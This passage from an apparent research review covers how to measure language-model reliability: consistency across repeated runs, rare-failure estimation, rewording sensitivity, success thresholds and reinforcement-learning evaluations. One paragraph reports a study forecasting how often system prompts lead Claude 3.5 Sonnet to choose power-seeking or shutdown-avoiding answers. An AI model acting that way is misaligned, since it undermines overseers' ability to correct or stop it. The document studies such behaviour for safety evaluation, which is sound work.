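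An earlier version of the study reported consistency between 30% and 75%, but an error in its formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. Its figures are therefore closer to the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The researchers also found that agents could look up some of GAIA's answers during the test, and they blocked this before producing the final results.

The study mainly found that reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

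How much slower the progress was depends on the choice of scores. Most models already handled tool failures and changed data formats well, so those scores had much less room to rise than accuracy did. The overall score also counts consistent failure as reliability. A slow rise in the overall score therefore doesn't imply an equally slow rise in the reliable share at 0.9, though neither problem accounts for the mixed results on repeated tasks. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of scores is subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments.

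Rabanser and colleagues think high-stakes autonomous work needs "three to five nines" of accuracy, or 99.9% to 99.999%, but their experiments don't test this. In the post announcing the study, they reject a straight-line projection of their own data, which would have agents reaching 100% reliability within three years, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. Going from 99% to 99.9% would then take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. They also limit the accuracy requirement to agents that act without review. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can still be useful if a programmer checks its work.

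### Estimating five-nines accuracy

A model with a 99.999% success rate fails on one input in 100,000. Estimating that failure rate to within about 10% (one standard error) takes around ten million runs if the inputs are chosen at random. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduce this number by learning which inputs are likely to cause failures and testing those more often.

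The researchers started with nine GSM8K problems and turned each into a template with replaceable names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions per template. In one template, the question is how many of a juggler's balls are blue golf balls, and the number of balls and the fractions vary. The model answered each version several times, and the system returned the majority answer. They then used the cross-entropy method, an established way to estimate the probability of rare events.

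1. Draw a sample of versions, with every value of each name and number equally likely.
2. Find the versions on which the majority answer was wrong, and make the values in them more likely in the next sample.
3. Repeat this for ten rounds, so that the samples contain more and more failures.
4. Mix the learned distribution with the original one, so that every version still has some chance of selection.
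5. Estimate the failure rate from the samples, giving less weight to versions that the new distribution selects too often.

The weights in the last step prevent the concentrated sampling from exaggerating the failure rate. If P(z) is the original chance of choosing version z and Q(z) is the new one, each failure counts as P(z)/Q(z). A version that is now ten times as likely to appear therefore counts for one-tenth as much. The estimate is

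(1/N) Σ f(zᵢ) P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ),

where N is the number of samples and f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

The largest reduction in samples was an exceptional case. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with 16 votes per answer, the method needed 156 times fewer samples for the same precision. With eight votes on the same template, the reduction was about threefold, and with four votes there was almost none. Most reductions were more than twofold, but they were small where failures were common or widely spread. These figures are also the best results across several sample sizes, so an evaluator who had to choose a size in advance might see a smaller reduction.

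The method works because failures were heavily concentrated. For each of the three models, the researchers give an example in which a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures on a template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often failed a problem about mixing sugar and water when the ratio included one cup of water, because it unnecessarily converted the cup into 16 teaspoons. gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, tended to miscalculate in a problem about golf balls when 2/7 of them were blue.

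Models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark could still differ in how often they make rare errors. On one template with 16 votes, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed 0.061% of the time and gpt-oss 0.025%.

These figures are average failure rates over all versions of a problem, and they apply to majority answers, not single runs. Kim and colleagues don't estimate how many versions reach a given success probability, but the average sets a lower limit on that share. With gpt-oss's failure rate of 0.025%, at least 99.7% of versions must have a success probability of 0.9 or more. The lower limit drops to about 75% at a threshold of 0.999, and at 0.9999 the average no longer guarantees that any versions reach the threshold.

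At thresholds above 0.999, the reliable share depends on how concentrated the failures are. If 0.025% of versions always failed and the rest never did, the reliable share would be 99.975% at every threshold up to 1. If every version failed 0.025% of the time, the share would be 100% at 0.999 and 0% at 0.9999. Both cases have the same average failure rate, but only the first has a small set of inputs to fix or avoid.

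Failures may be less concentrated than this even when a single value accounts for most of them. Suppose a number in a template has 20 equally likely values, and one of them accounts for 82% of the failures. If the average failure rate is 0.025%, versions with that value succeed 99.6% of the time on average. A few of those versions might fail every time, or all of them might fail occasionally.

Majority voting makes the concentrated pattern more likely, because extra votes push each version's success probability towards 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues found that failures became more concentrated as they added votes. They expect their method to save less with single runs, whose failures are more scattered. They tested only fairly small models.

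### How often a query reliably triggers unwanted behaviour

The same measure can describe behaviour that a developer wants to prevent. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Behaviour frequency is then the share of queries whose elicitation probability is greater than a threshold τ, so a lower frequency is better.

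If the unwanted behaviour is failure at a task, each measure can be calculated from the other. A prompt falls short of a success threshold of 0.9 when its failure probability is above 0.1, so the behaviour frequency at 0.1 is 1 − R(0.9).

The share is hard to measure for serious misbehaviour because it may be tiny. If only one query in 50,000 triggers the behaviour more than half the time, a test with 1,000 queries will probably contain none of them, but a model that handles millions of queries will still receive many. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the share from the highest elicitation probabilities in the test, even if all of them are below the threshold.

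They convert each elicitation probability q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which rises as q rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score is approximately a straight line:

log(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the score for the chosen threshold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1% have an elicitation probability above 0.01 and 0.1% are above 0.1. A line through those two points gives a share of about 0.002%, or one query in 54,000, above 0.5.

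The main test used queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the share that would score above thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They chose thresholds that too few sampled queries exceeded to measure this share directly. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about six or seven, compared with 2,000 or more for a simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores.

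They also tested whether different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. At a threshold of 0.5, their forecasts of the share of system prompts that would do this were wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. The questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to open-ended use.

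Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates matter most because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

All these forecasts depend on just ten observations and assume that the line stays straight beyond them, which so little data can't guarantee. They also assume that future queries resemble the test queries, but Jones and colleagues warn that people trying to misuse a model may change their queries in response to its answers. Most of the tests calculated elicitation probabilities directly from the model's token probabilities. Estimating them from repeated replies takes much more computation, so the researchers tried that only on a smaller scale, with similarly encouraging results.

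A behaviour can be likely to occur even when its behaviour frequency is zero. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.0001, none exceeds a threshold of 0.01, but the chance of at least one bad reply is more than 99.99%. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to trigger the behaviour.

### Repeating safety tests

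Safety benchmarks often test each prompt only once or a few times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) compared that practice with repeated testing of GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The test used about 90 prompts covering 18 risk categories. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature zero, then up to 100 times.

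For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the longer test. Some decline is expected because every extra run is another chance to fail. The share with no failures estimates pass^3 in the short test and pass^100 in the long one, and neither is the reliable share at a fixed threshold.

Broadwater's results also depended heavily on what counted as a failure. If only harmful replies count, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%, a ratio of about four. Also counting replies that should have been refusals raises Gemma's rate to 19.5% but GPT-OSS's only to 1.7%, a ratio of about 11. Counting gibberish as well leaves Gemma at 19.5% but raises GPT-OSS to 7.8%, so the ratio drops to 2.5. Changing the scoring rule can change prompts' success probabilities, so it can shift the share of prompts above the threshold as much as changing the threshold does.

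Broadwater uses these rates to estimate how many incidents to expect in use. For example, a 19.5% failure rate would produce about 19,500 failures in 100,000 requests. This calculation needs only the average rate, provided that real requests resemble those in the test.

Broadwater found that estimates of the failure rate changed little after 20 to 50 runs per prompt. That many runs may be enough for an average over 90 prompts, but showing that a particular prompt is safe at a threshold of 0.99 takes 299 runs without a failure.

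## When the same request is worded differently

So far, each success probability has been for a prompt with fixed wording. But people rarely word the same request identically, and a model that always succeeds on one wording may fail on another. An evaluator can therefore define a request's success probability as either the chance that a run succeeds on one particular wording or the chance that it succeeds on a wording drawn at random from many with the same meaning.

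The two definitions can give very different reliable shares. Suppose a model always succeeds on nine out of ten wordings of every request and always fails on the tenth. A benchmark contains 100 of these requests, each in one randomly chosen wording. Rerunning the benchmark would show a success probability of 1 for about 90 prompts and 0 for about ten, so the reliable share would be about 90% at every threshold. Across wordings, every request has a success probability of 0.9, so the reliable share is 100% at a threshold of 0.9 and 0% at 0.95. The expected average success rate is 90% under both definitions.

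The right definition depends on who writes the prompts. If a company's software sends the same text every day, the company only needs the success rate over repeated runs of that text. If thousands of customers phrase the request themselves, it needs the probability of success across wordings. Even then, a probability of 0.9 could mean that the model fails occasionally for every customer or that it fails every time for one customer in ten.

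### Testing requests in several wordings

Faghih and colleagues applied the reliable share to different wordings of the same request in October 2026. They tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks: SimpleQA and TruthfulQA (factual questions), GSM8K and MATH-500 (mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge) and BFCL (correct use of software tools).

The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite each request several times. They instructed it to change the structure in some rewrites, such as by reordering the clauses, and to use a particular tone in others, such as formal or casual. They then filtered the results.

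1. They discarded rewrites that shared more than 80% of their words with the original.
2. They used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether each remaining rewrite asked for the same thing.
3. They used a third model to check that the original implied the rewrite and the rewrite implied the original.

The analysis included only requests with at least five valid wordings. This left 106 to 902 requests per benchmark, and the median number of wordings per request ranged from seven to ten across benchmarks. Every model answered the same wordings, usually once each, and always generated the most likely next token. A model's estimated success probability on a request is the fraction of that request's wordings it answered correctly.

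Five people checked 1,072 pairs of wordings from three of the benchmarks and agreed with the automatic verification on 96.9% to 98.0% of them. Even a small error rate could matter, because one faulty rewrite can stop a request from counting as solved under every wording. On GSM8K, the checkers disagreed with 2.3% of the verification results. If that share of rewrites were faulty and the errors were spread evenly, about 13% of problems with six rewrites would have at least one faulty rewrite.

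The table gives the median across models for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on original wording | Solved under every wording | Solved under at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| BFCL | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |

A model's accuracy on the original wording always lies between the other two figures, because the original is one of the wordings tested. On TruthfulQA, the typical model got some wordings right and others wrong for 55% of the questions. The last column is less informative for MMLU, because a model that guessed at random among four options each time would get at least one of seven wordings right 87% of the time.

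A single wording can also mislead an evaluator who wants to study a model's mistakes. Of the GSM8K problems that the median model failed in their original wording, it solved 64% in at least one other wording and 28% in most wordings. For 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions, the result on the original wording was the opposite of the result on most wordings.

### Models with nearly equal scores

Four models had GSM8K accuracies within 2.8 points of each other, but the shares of problems they solved under every wording differed by up to 11.1 points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 13.7). The models solved almost the same share of problems at least once, and the gap appeared only as the threshold approached 1.

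On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen-3 1.7B had almost equal averages across wordings. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed and 6.8 points behind when one was enough. On the requests each model could solve at all, Qwen needed an average of 1.92 attempts to get a success and GPT-5.4-Mini needed 1.50. A system that retries until it succeeds would therefore make about 28% more calls with Qwen, but would solve more requests. Reversals like this, described earlier, affected about half of the pairs with nearly equal averages.

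A model that is slightly more accurate on the original wording may still have fewer requests that it solves under every wording. This happened in 40 (24%) of 164 pairs of models whose accuracies were within three points of each other. The difference was statistically significant in only 16 of those 40 pairs, so chance may explain many of the others.

Accuracy ranks models well when they differ more widely. Across all models, the ranking by accuracy closely matched the ranking by share solved under every wording, with a Kendall correlation of 0.83 to 0.93, where 1 means the same order. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks with five rewrites of each question. The accuracy rankings on the original and reworded questions correlated above 0.9. Rewording is therefore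 unlikely to put a weak model ahead of a much stronger one, but it can change the order of two similar models.

### Rewording compared with rerunning

Some of the variation across wordings might be due to chance, since a model can succeed on a prompt once and fail on the same prompt the next time. To separate chance from the effect of wording, Faghih and colleagues gave four models 402 requests from three benchmarks, each in seven wordings, and ran every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7.

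In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to the same request were more likely to be split, with one right and one wrong, when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen-3 8B's answers were split 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% with different wording. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which answered only about 1% of questions correctly and so had little room to vary.

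The gap between the two rates measures how much the success probability depends on wording. Let p_f be the success probability on wording f, and let a be the mean of p_f over all wordings of a request. Two runs of wording f disagree with probability 2p_f(1 − p_f), while runs of two independently chosen wordings disagree with probability 2a(1 − a). Averaging the first expression over wordings and subtracting it from the second gives

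2a(1 − a) − mean of 2p_f(1 − p_f) = 2 × variance of p_f.

For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the gap of 10.6 points implies an average variance of 0.053, or a standard deviation of about 0.23, between wordings of the same question. Because a variance can't be negative, changing the wording could have reduced disagreement only by chance. The experiment adds the size of the effect and evidence that it was large enough to detect in almost every case.

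Spreading five attempts over five wordings, instead of running one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. As an extreme example, suppose half the wordings always work and half never do. Five runs of one randomly chosen wording then all succeed 50% of the time and all fail the other 50%. Five independently chosen wordings all succeed only 3% of the time, but at least one succeeds 97% of the time. Rerunning one wording to measure pass^k therefore overstates a model's reliability for users who phrase things differently, and using it to measure pass@k understates what they could achieve by rephrasing after a failure.

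Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) had made a similar comparison in *SCORE*, using older open models. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy varied by 0.8% to 3.4% between random seeds and by 2% to 7.9% between prompts. But the prompts differed in more than phrasing, since only some asked for step-by-step reasoning. They also measured how often a model gave the same answer to a question when the prompt changed, whether or not the answer was right. On one benchmark, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B were about equally consistent, at 72% and 70.8%, but Llama-3.1 was 6.6 points more accurate.

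### Changes that improve accuracy but not reliability

Faghih and colleagues also compared results before and after changes such as moving to a larger model or turning on a reasoning mode. They made 119 of these comparisons, each on one benchmark. The Qwen3 models have an optional "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. The table shows the effect of turning it on, averaged over six model sizes.

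| Benchmark | Accuracy on original wording | Solved under every wording | Solved under at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 39.5% → 54.0% | 13.7% → 23.9% | 69.7% → 80.0% |
| GSM8K | 89.6% → 92.9% | 70.5% → 78.3% | 96.4% → 97.4% |
| MATH-500 | 84.4% → 93.7% | 65.7% → 77.2% | 92.9% → 97.6% |
| MMLU | 70.1% → 67.1% | 51.6% → 40.6% | 86.3% → 89.5% |
| BFCL | 70.6% → 74.9% | 51.4% → 55.2% | 80.9% → 87.5% |

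With thinking, the share of GSM8K questions solved under every wording rose by more than twice as much as accuracy. On MMLU, the models solved more questions at least once with thinking, but fewer under every wording. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose 6.2 points while its share solved under every wording fell 4.4 points, so whether thinking helped depends on the measure. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell 7.1 points, and its share solved under every wording fell 23.2 points. Some of these losses could come from scoring errors, because the evaluators had to extract each multiple-choice answer from the model's reply.

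Changing the instructions can also help on one benchmark and hurt on another. Software that rewrites instructions to improve a model's score raised the share of questions solved under every wording from 19.2% to 28.3% on TruthfulQA but lowered it from 60.0% to 57.0% on GSM8K.

Some changes in individual results are noise. When the researchers reran four unchanged models on GSM8K, the estimated success probability changed for 5.5% to 11.6% of problems, even though the software always chose the most likely token. Moving up one model size changed it for 29% of problems on average, raising it for 24% and lowering it for 5%. Noise should raise it about as often as it lowers it, so noise can't explain that imbalance.

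### The limits of testing a few wordings

As with repeated runs, the share of requests solved under every wording can only fall as the evaluator adds wordings. A request with a success probability of 0.95 across wordings has a 70% chance of being solved under all of seven independently chosen wordings, and a 60% chance under all of ten. Lunardi and colleagues similarly found that the share of questions to which models always gave the same answer fell with each rewrite they added.

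The figures for BFCL and GSM8K are not directly comparable because BFCL has a median of ten wordings per request and GSM8K has a median of seven. Comparing models on the same benchmark is safer because every model gets the same wordings.

Lowering the threshold to 0.9 makes a difference only for requests with at least ten wordings. With fewer, a single failure brings the success rate below 0.9, so every wording must still succeed. The same is true of repeated runs.

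Faghih and colleagues suggest testing two wordings on half the requests, which takes as many prompts as one ordinary benchmark run. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 requests, the resulting estimates were nearly always within five points for both the average score and the share of requests solved under both wordings. The method is therefore a practical way to detect sensitivity to wording, but succeeding twice is much easier than succeeding seven times.

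Machine-written rewrites may also make models look more reliable than they would be with real users. One model wrote all the rewrites in tidy English, and the filters removed doubtful cases. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) compared such rewrites with messier changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in accuracy from each type of change.

| Model | Rewrites by an LLM | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes |
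|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 points | 6.49 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.66 points | 9.32 points |

Romanou and colleagues suggest that an LLM's rewrites may make questions easier by standardizing the language. Faghih and colleagues also simplify by weighting all phrasings equally, though real users prefer some to others. The models they tested were mostly small. The open ones had at most 32 billion parameters, and the newest from OpenAI was GPT-5.4-Mini. Larger current models may be less sensitive to wording, but the study can't show by how much.

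### Is sensitivity to wording a scoring artifact?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from poor scoring. Many earlier evaluations compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, or searched its reply for a rigid pattern, so they could mark a correct answer wrong because of its form.

Rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. Hua and colleagues put ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, into 12 templates with different instructions and answer formats. When they scored Gemma-2 by the probabilities it gave the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another LLM judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was about half a point. Using the LLM judge also raised the average correlation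 between the templates' rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, found the same weakness by training small models on the same documents in English and in Spanish. The English model led by 71.6% to 66.3% on easy science questions when scored by option probabilities, but the two models scored 33.1% and 33.2% when they had to write their answers. The researchers propose paraphrasing every option and scoring it by its most probable version, which shrank such gaps. This method suits a test of whether a model knows a fact in some form but, like success under at least one wording, it doesn't measure how dependably the model uses that knowledge.

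These studies are good evidence against measuring sensitivity by option probabilities, but individual results still vary when the scoring is sound. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They take this as a sign that templates hardly matter, but the other 27% of questions had mixed results, although the templates didn't reword the questions themselves.

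An average can stay the same while many individual results change, because gains and losses can cancel out. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, an earlier study of 13 models by Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA whether it was scored on the original wording of each question or on its majority result across wordings. Yet the two results differed on 23% of the questions. Some of those differences were between a wrong answer and no answer, which both count as failures.

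Better scoring therefore removes most of the large swings in average accuracy, but it doesn't remove the variation on individual questions, which determines the share of prompts above the success threshold. The October study by Faghih and colleagues avoids the problem with option probabilities because it scored written answers and tool calls.

Faulty rewrites are a more plausible source of error in that kind of study. In their earlier work, Faghih and colleagues tried a stricter check on GSM8K that required GPT-5 to agree that each rewrite had the same meaning. With this check, the share of problems on which the original and majority results differed fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-Mini, but stayed at about 22% for Mistral 7B. Bad rewrites probably explained much of the strongest models' apparent sensitivity but very little of the weakest models'. The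 October study used GPT-5 as a judge from the start.

Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's results to changes in the prompt. They split the total variance into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. If the three invented models' success probabilities applied to versions of the same question, variance between versions would make up 100% of the total for Model A, 0% for Model B and 79% for Model C. The measure therefore describes how mixed the results are, not how many questions meet a threshold. Because they ran each version only once, their figure includes ordinary variation between runs, and they treat it as an upper limit. The figure covers typos and stray characters as well as rewording.

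### Similar requests with different details

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to prompts that are similar but not equivalent. Its score, reliable@k, counts a case only if the model succeeds on all k related prompts. The test set combines 541 prompts containing instructions that software can check, such as a word limit, with nine variants of each. Three variants reword the prompt, three add a harmless extra instruction, and three change the task or a requirement, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

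GPT-5 succeeded on 95.9% of the original prompts, but it succeeded on all ten versions of a prompt in 78.4% of cases. Among the 26 open models, Gemma-3 27B ranked 17th on the original prompts but 7th when models had to succeed on all ten versions.

A drop of this size doesn't by itself show that a model is unusually fragile. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of success on each version, independent of the others, it would pass all ten in only 66% of cases. Its actual score was higher, so its failures were concentrated in fewer cases.

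Rewording lowered success the least of the three changes. LLaMA-3.3-70B, the best open model, succeeded on 92.1% of the original prompts. It passed the original and all three rewordings in 88.9% of cases, compared with 80.0% for the extra instructions and 80.6% for the changed tasks or requirements.

Reliable@10 therefore mostly tests whether success carries over to neighboring tasks, rather than whether one request works however a user phrases it. It is still relevant to anyone who tests a few prompts and expects similar ones to work. In a pilot experiment by Dong and colleagues with Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many cases fail.

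## How the threshold changes rankings and verdicts on training

Changing the threshold can reverse the ranking of two models or determine whether a training method counts as an improvement. It does this without changing any request's success probability, which rewording the request can change.

### A lead that disappears

Liu and colleagues tested their G-Pass@k score on LiveMathBench, a bilingual set of mathematics competition and exam problems. They ran each model 48 times on every problem and used the results to estimate its chance of succeeding in at least 8, at least 12 or all of 16 attempts. They also recorded single-answer accuracy, where the model answers once, always choosing the most likely next token.

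| Model | Single answer | At least 8 of 16 | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.1% | 55.9% | 47.3% | 31.0% |
| Mistral Large | 41.6% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.1% | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro leads Mistral Large by 17.5 points on single answers and by 10.2 points when 12 of 16 attempts must succeed. When all 16 must succeed, Mistral Large leads by 1.9 points. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, but the same kind of reversal could occur between stronger models.

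The reason may be that Gemini could sometimes solve hard problems that Mistral almost never solved. Those problems raise Gemini's average but add almost nothing under the strictest requirement. On problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, Gemini solved 60.0% at least once in 16 attempts and Mistral only 18.2%, but Gemini solved just 4.3% every time and Mistral 6.1%. On problems from China's college entrance examination, each model succeeded in all 16 attempts on about half the problems.

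Mistral's lead of 1.9 points, reported without a margin of error, is too small to rank it first. The ranking reverses more clearly between two Qwen models specialized in mathematics. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, the 72-billion-parameter model got 71.6% of single answers right and the 7-billion-parameter model got 65.7%. When all 16 attempts had to succeed, the smaller model led 57.6% to 46.0%.

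Single answers and repeated runs used different settings, though, which can distort such comparisons. The average success rate over 16 sampled attempts equals the mean of the G-Pass@16 scores for at least 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 16 successes. The published scores for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output imply a sampled average of at least 75.5%, but only 67.7% of its single answers were right. The reversal between Gemini and Mistral doesn't depend on this mismatch, because Gemini is also 16.5 points ahead at 8 of 16 successes, a score that comes from the same sampled runs as the strictest one.

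DeepSeek R1, the best model in the test, falls from 81.1% to 69.5%. Liu and colleagues take such drops as evidence of unstable reasoning, but even a model with a success probability of 0.95 on every problem would score only 44% on this test. By the limits on R(τ) given earlier, R1's score implies a success probability of 0.9 or more on at least 63% of the problems.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

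The choice of threshold also underlies a dispute about training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each training problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This usually raises average accuracy, but researchers disagree about whether the model has learned to solve new problems or has only become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

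According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the trained model leads on pass@1, but the base model (the model before this training) overtakes it on pass@k once k reaches the hundreds. The base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could. With up to 1,024 attempts, only 0–1% of the problems in two mathematics benchmarks were solvable by the trained model but not the base model. Many researchers concluded that the training narrows what a model can do.

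The verdict on training depends on τ, as an invented benchmark of 100 problems shows. Before training, a model has a success probability of 0.6 on 50 problems and 0.005 on the 50 harder ones. After training, its success probability is 0.95 on the first 50, still 0.005 on 20 of the harder ones, and 0 on the remaining 30.

| | Average | pass@1,000 | R(0.001) | R(0.5) | R(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
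| Before training | 30% | 99.7% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| After training | 48% | 69.9% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

After training, the set of problems the model can solve has shrunk at a threshold of 0.001, stayed the same at 0.5 and grown from zero problems at 0.9. Pass@1,000 gives the same result as the lowest threshold because half its weight falls on thresholds below 0.0007.

Training can plausibly remove rare successes. If it samples eight attempts per problem, a problem with a success probability of 0.005 gives no success 96% of the time, so there is usually nothing to reinforce. Updates from other problems still change the model. Yang cites work that attributes this loss to hard prompts whose rare successes are missing from such small groups.

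### The objection that many tries reward guessing

The evidence from large k could reflect guessing, the concern that led Dragoi and colleagues to propose the reliable share. On their probability problems, which had only 30 different answers, the base model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. But 200 random guesses among 30 equally likely answers would include the right one 99.9% of the time.

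On a second version of that set, which differed from the training problems, the base model was well ahead of the trained models when it had many attempts. It also did well at thresholds below 0.01, but its reliable share had dropped sharply by the time the threshold reached 0.025. Its advantage therefore came almost entirely from problems it solved less than once in 40 attempts.

Wen and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure scores only the final answer, but say the two ideas could work together.

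I find the guessing objection persuasive for short numerical answers. It is much weaker for mathematical proofs or long programs that must pass many tests, because a random guess is almost never right. On those tasks, a success probability of 0.001 can reflect real ability, and it can be useful if a checker picks out the correct attempt.

### Training methods at two thresholds

Dragoi and colleagues then trained a separate copy of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with each of several training methods and compared the copies' reliable shares. In one experiment, based on the Reasoning Gym collection, the copies trained on two kinds of algebra problem and were tested on a third, integration. In the other, based on the OMEGA mathematics benchmark, the test problems came from the same five topics as the training problems but differed in type or difficulty.

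| Method | Reasoning Gym: average | R(0.2) | R(0.8) | OMEGA: average | R(0.2) | R(0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 56.1% | 57.7% | 48.0% | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

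GRPO, a widely used method that rewards each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem, has the highest average on Reasoning Gym and the highest reliable share at a threshold of 0.2. At 0.8 it is third, 7.7 points behind KL-Cov, a method that restrains some updates to keep the model's answers varied. Their averages differ by only 1.1 points, so it is unsurprising that their order changes with the threshold. On OMEGA, KL-Cov leads at both thresholds, and only the order of the methods below it changes.

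The base model's share on OMEGA falls from 14.9% to 1.1% as the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.8. GRPO raises the share by about half at the lower threshold and multiplies it by almost 11 at the higher one. The gains in percentage points are much closer, at 7.7 and 10.9, and the larger ratio is mostly due to the base model's low share at the 0.8 threshold.

These results show that training can greatly increase the number of problems a model solves most of the time. They don't contradict Yue and colleagues, whose claim concerns success probabilities close to zero. The comparison between methods is fairly weak evidence of which is better, because the table has no margins of error and a second training run might give a different order.

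### Finishing, reliability and reach

Average accuracy can also rise because a model learns to finish within the token limit. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and evaluators normally limit how many they can use. If a model reaches the limit before answering, the attempt fails, however good the reasoning was.

Yang separated this effect from the others by comparing 20 released models trained with reinforcement learning, each with the reasoning model it started from. The 20 models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Both models in each pair attempted every problem eight times under the same token limits. The main tests were 300 physics problems and MATH-500.

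If a model finishes a fraction f of its attempts and gets a fraction a of the finished ones right, its accuracy is f × a. The change from base (1) to trained model (2) splits into two parts:

f₂a₂ − f₁a₁ = (f₂ − f₁)a₂ + f₁(a₂ − a₁).

The first part is the gain from finishing more attempts, and the second is the gain from getting more of the finished attempts right. Suppose the base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 70% of those right, while the trained model finishes 90% and gets 80% of those right. Accuracy rises 30 points, from 42% to 72%, with 24 points from finishing more often and 6 from what Yang calls reliability.

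Yang separates a third part, reach, from this calculation. Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the base model's score on problems where the trained model did. The subtraction matters because a model can easily fail eight times on a problem it sometimes solves.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy. The base models often just needed more tokens. On physics problems where a trained model had done better at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80% on the same problems.

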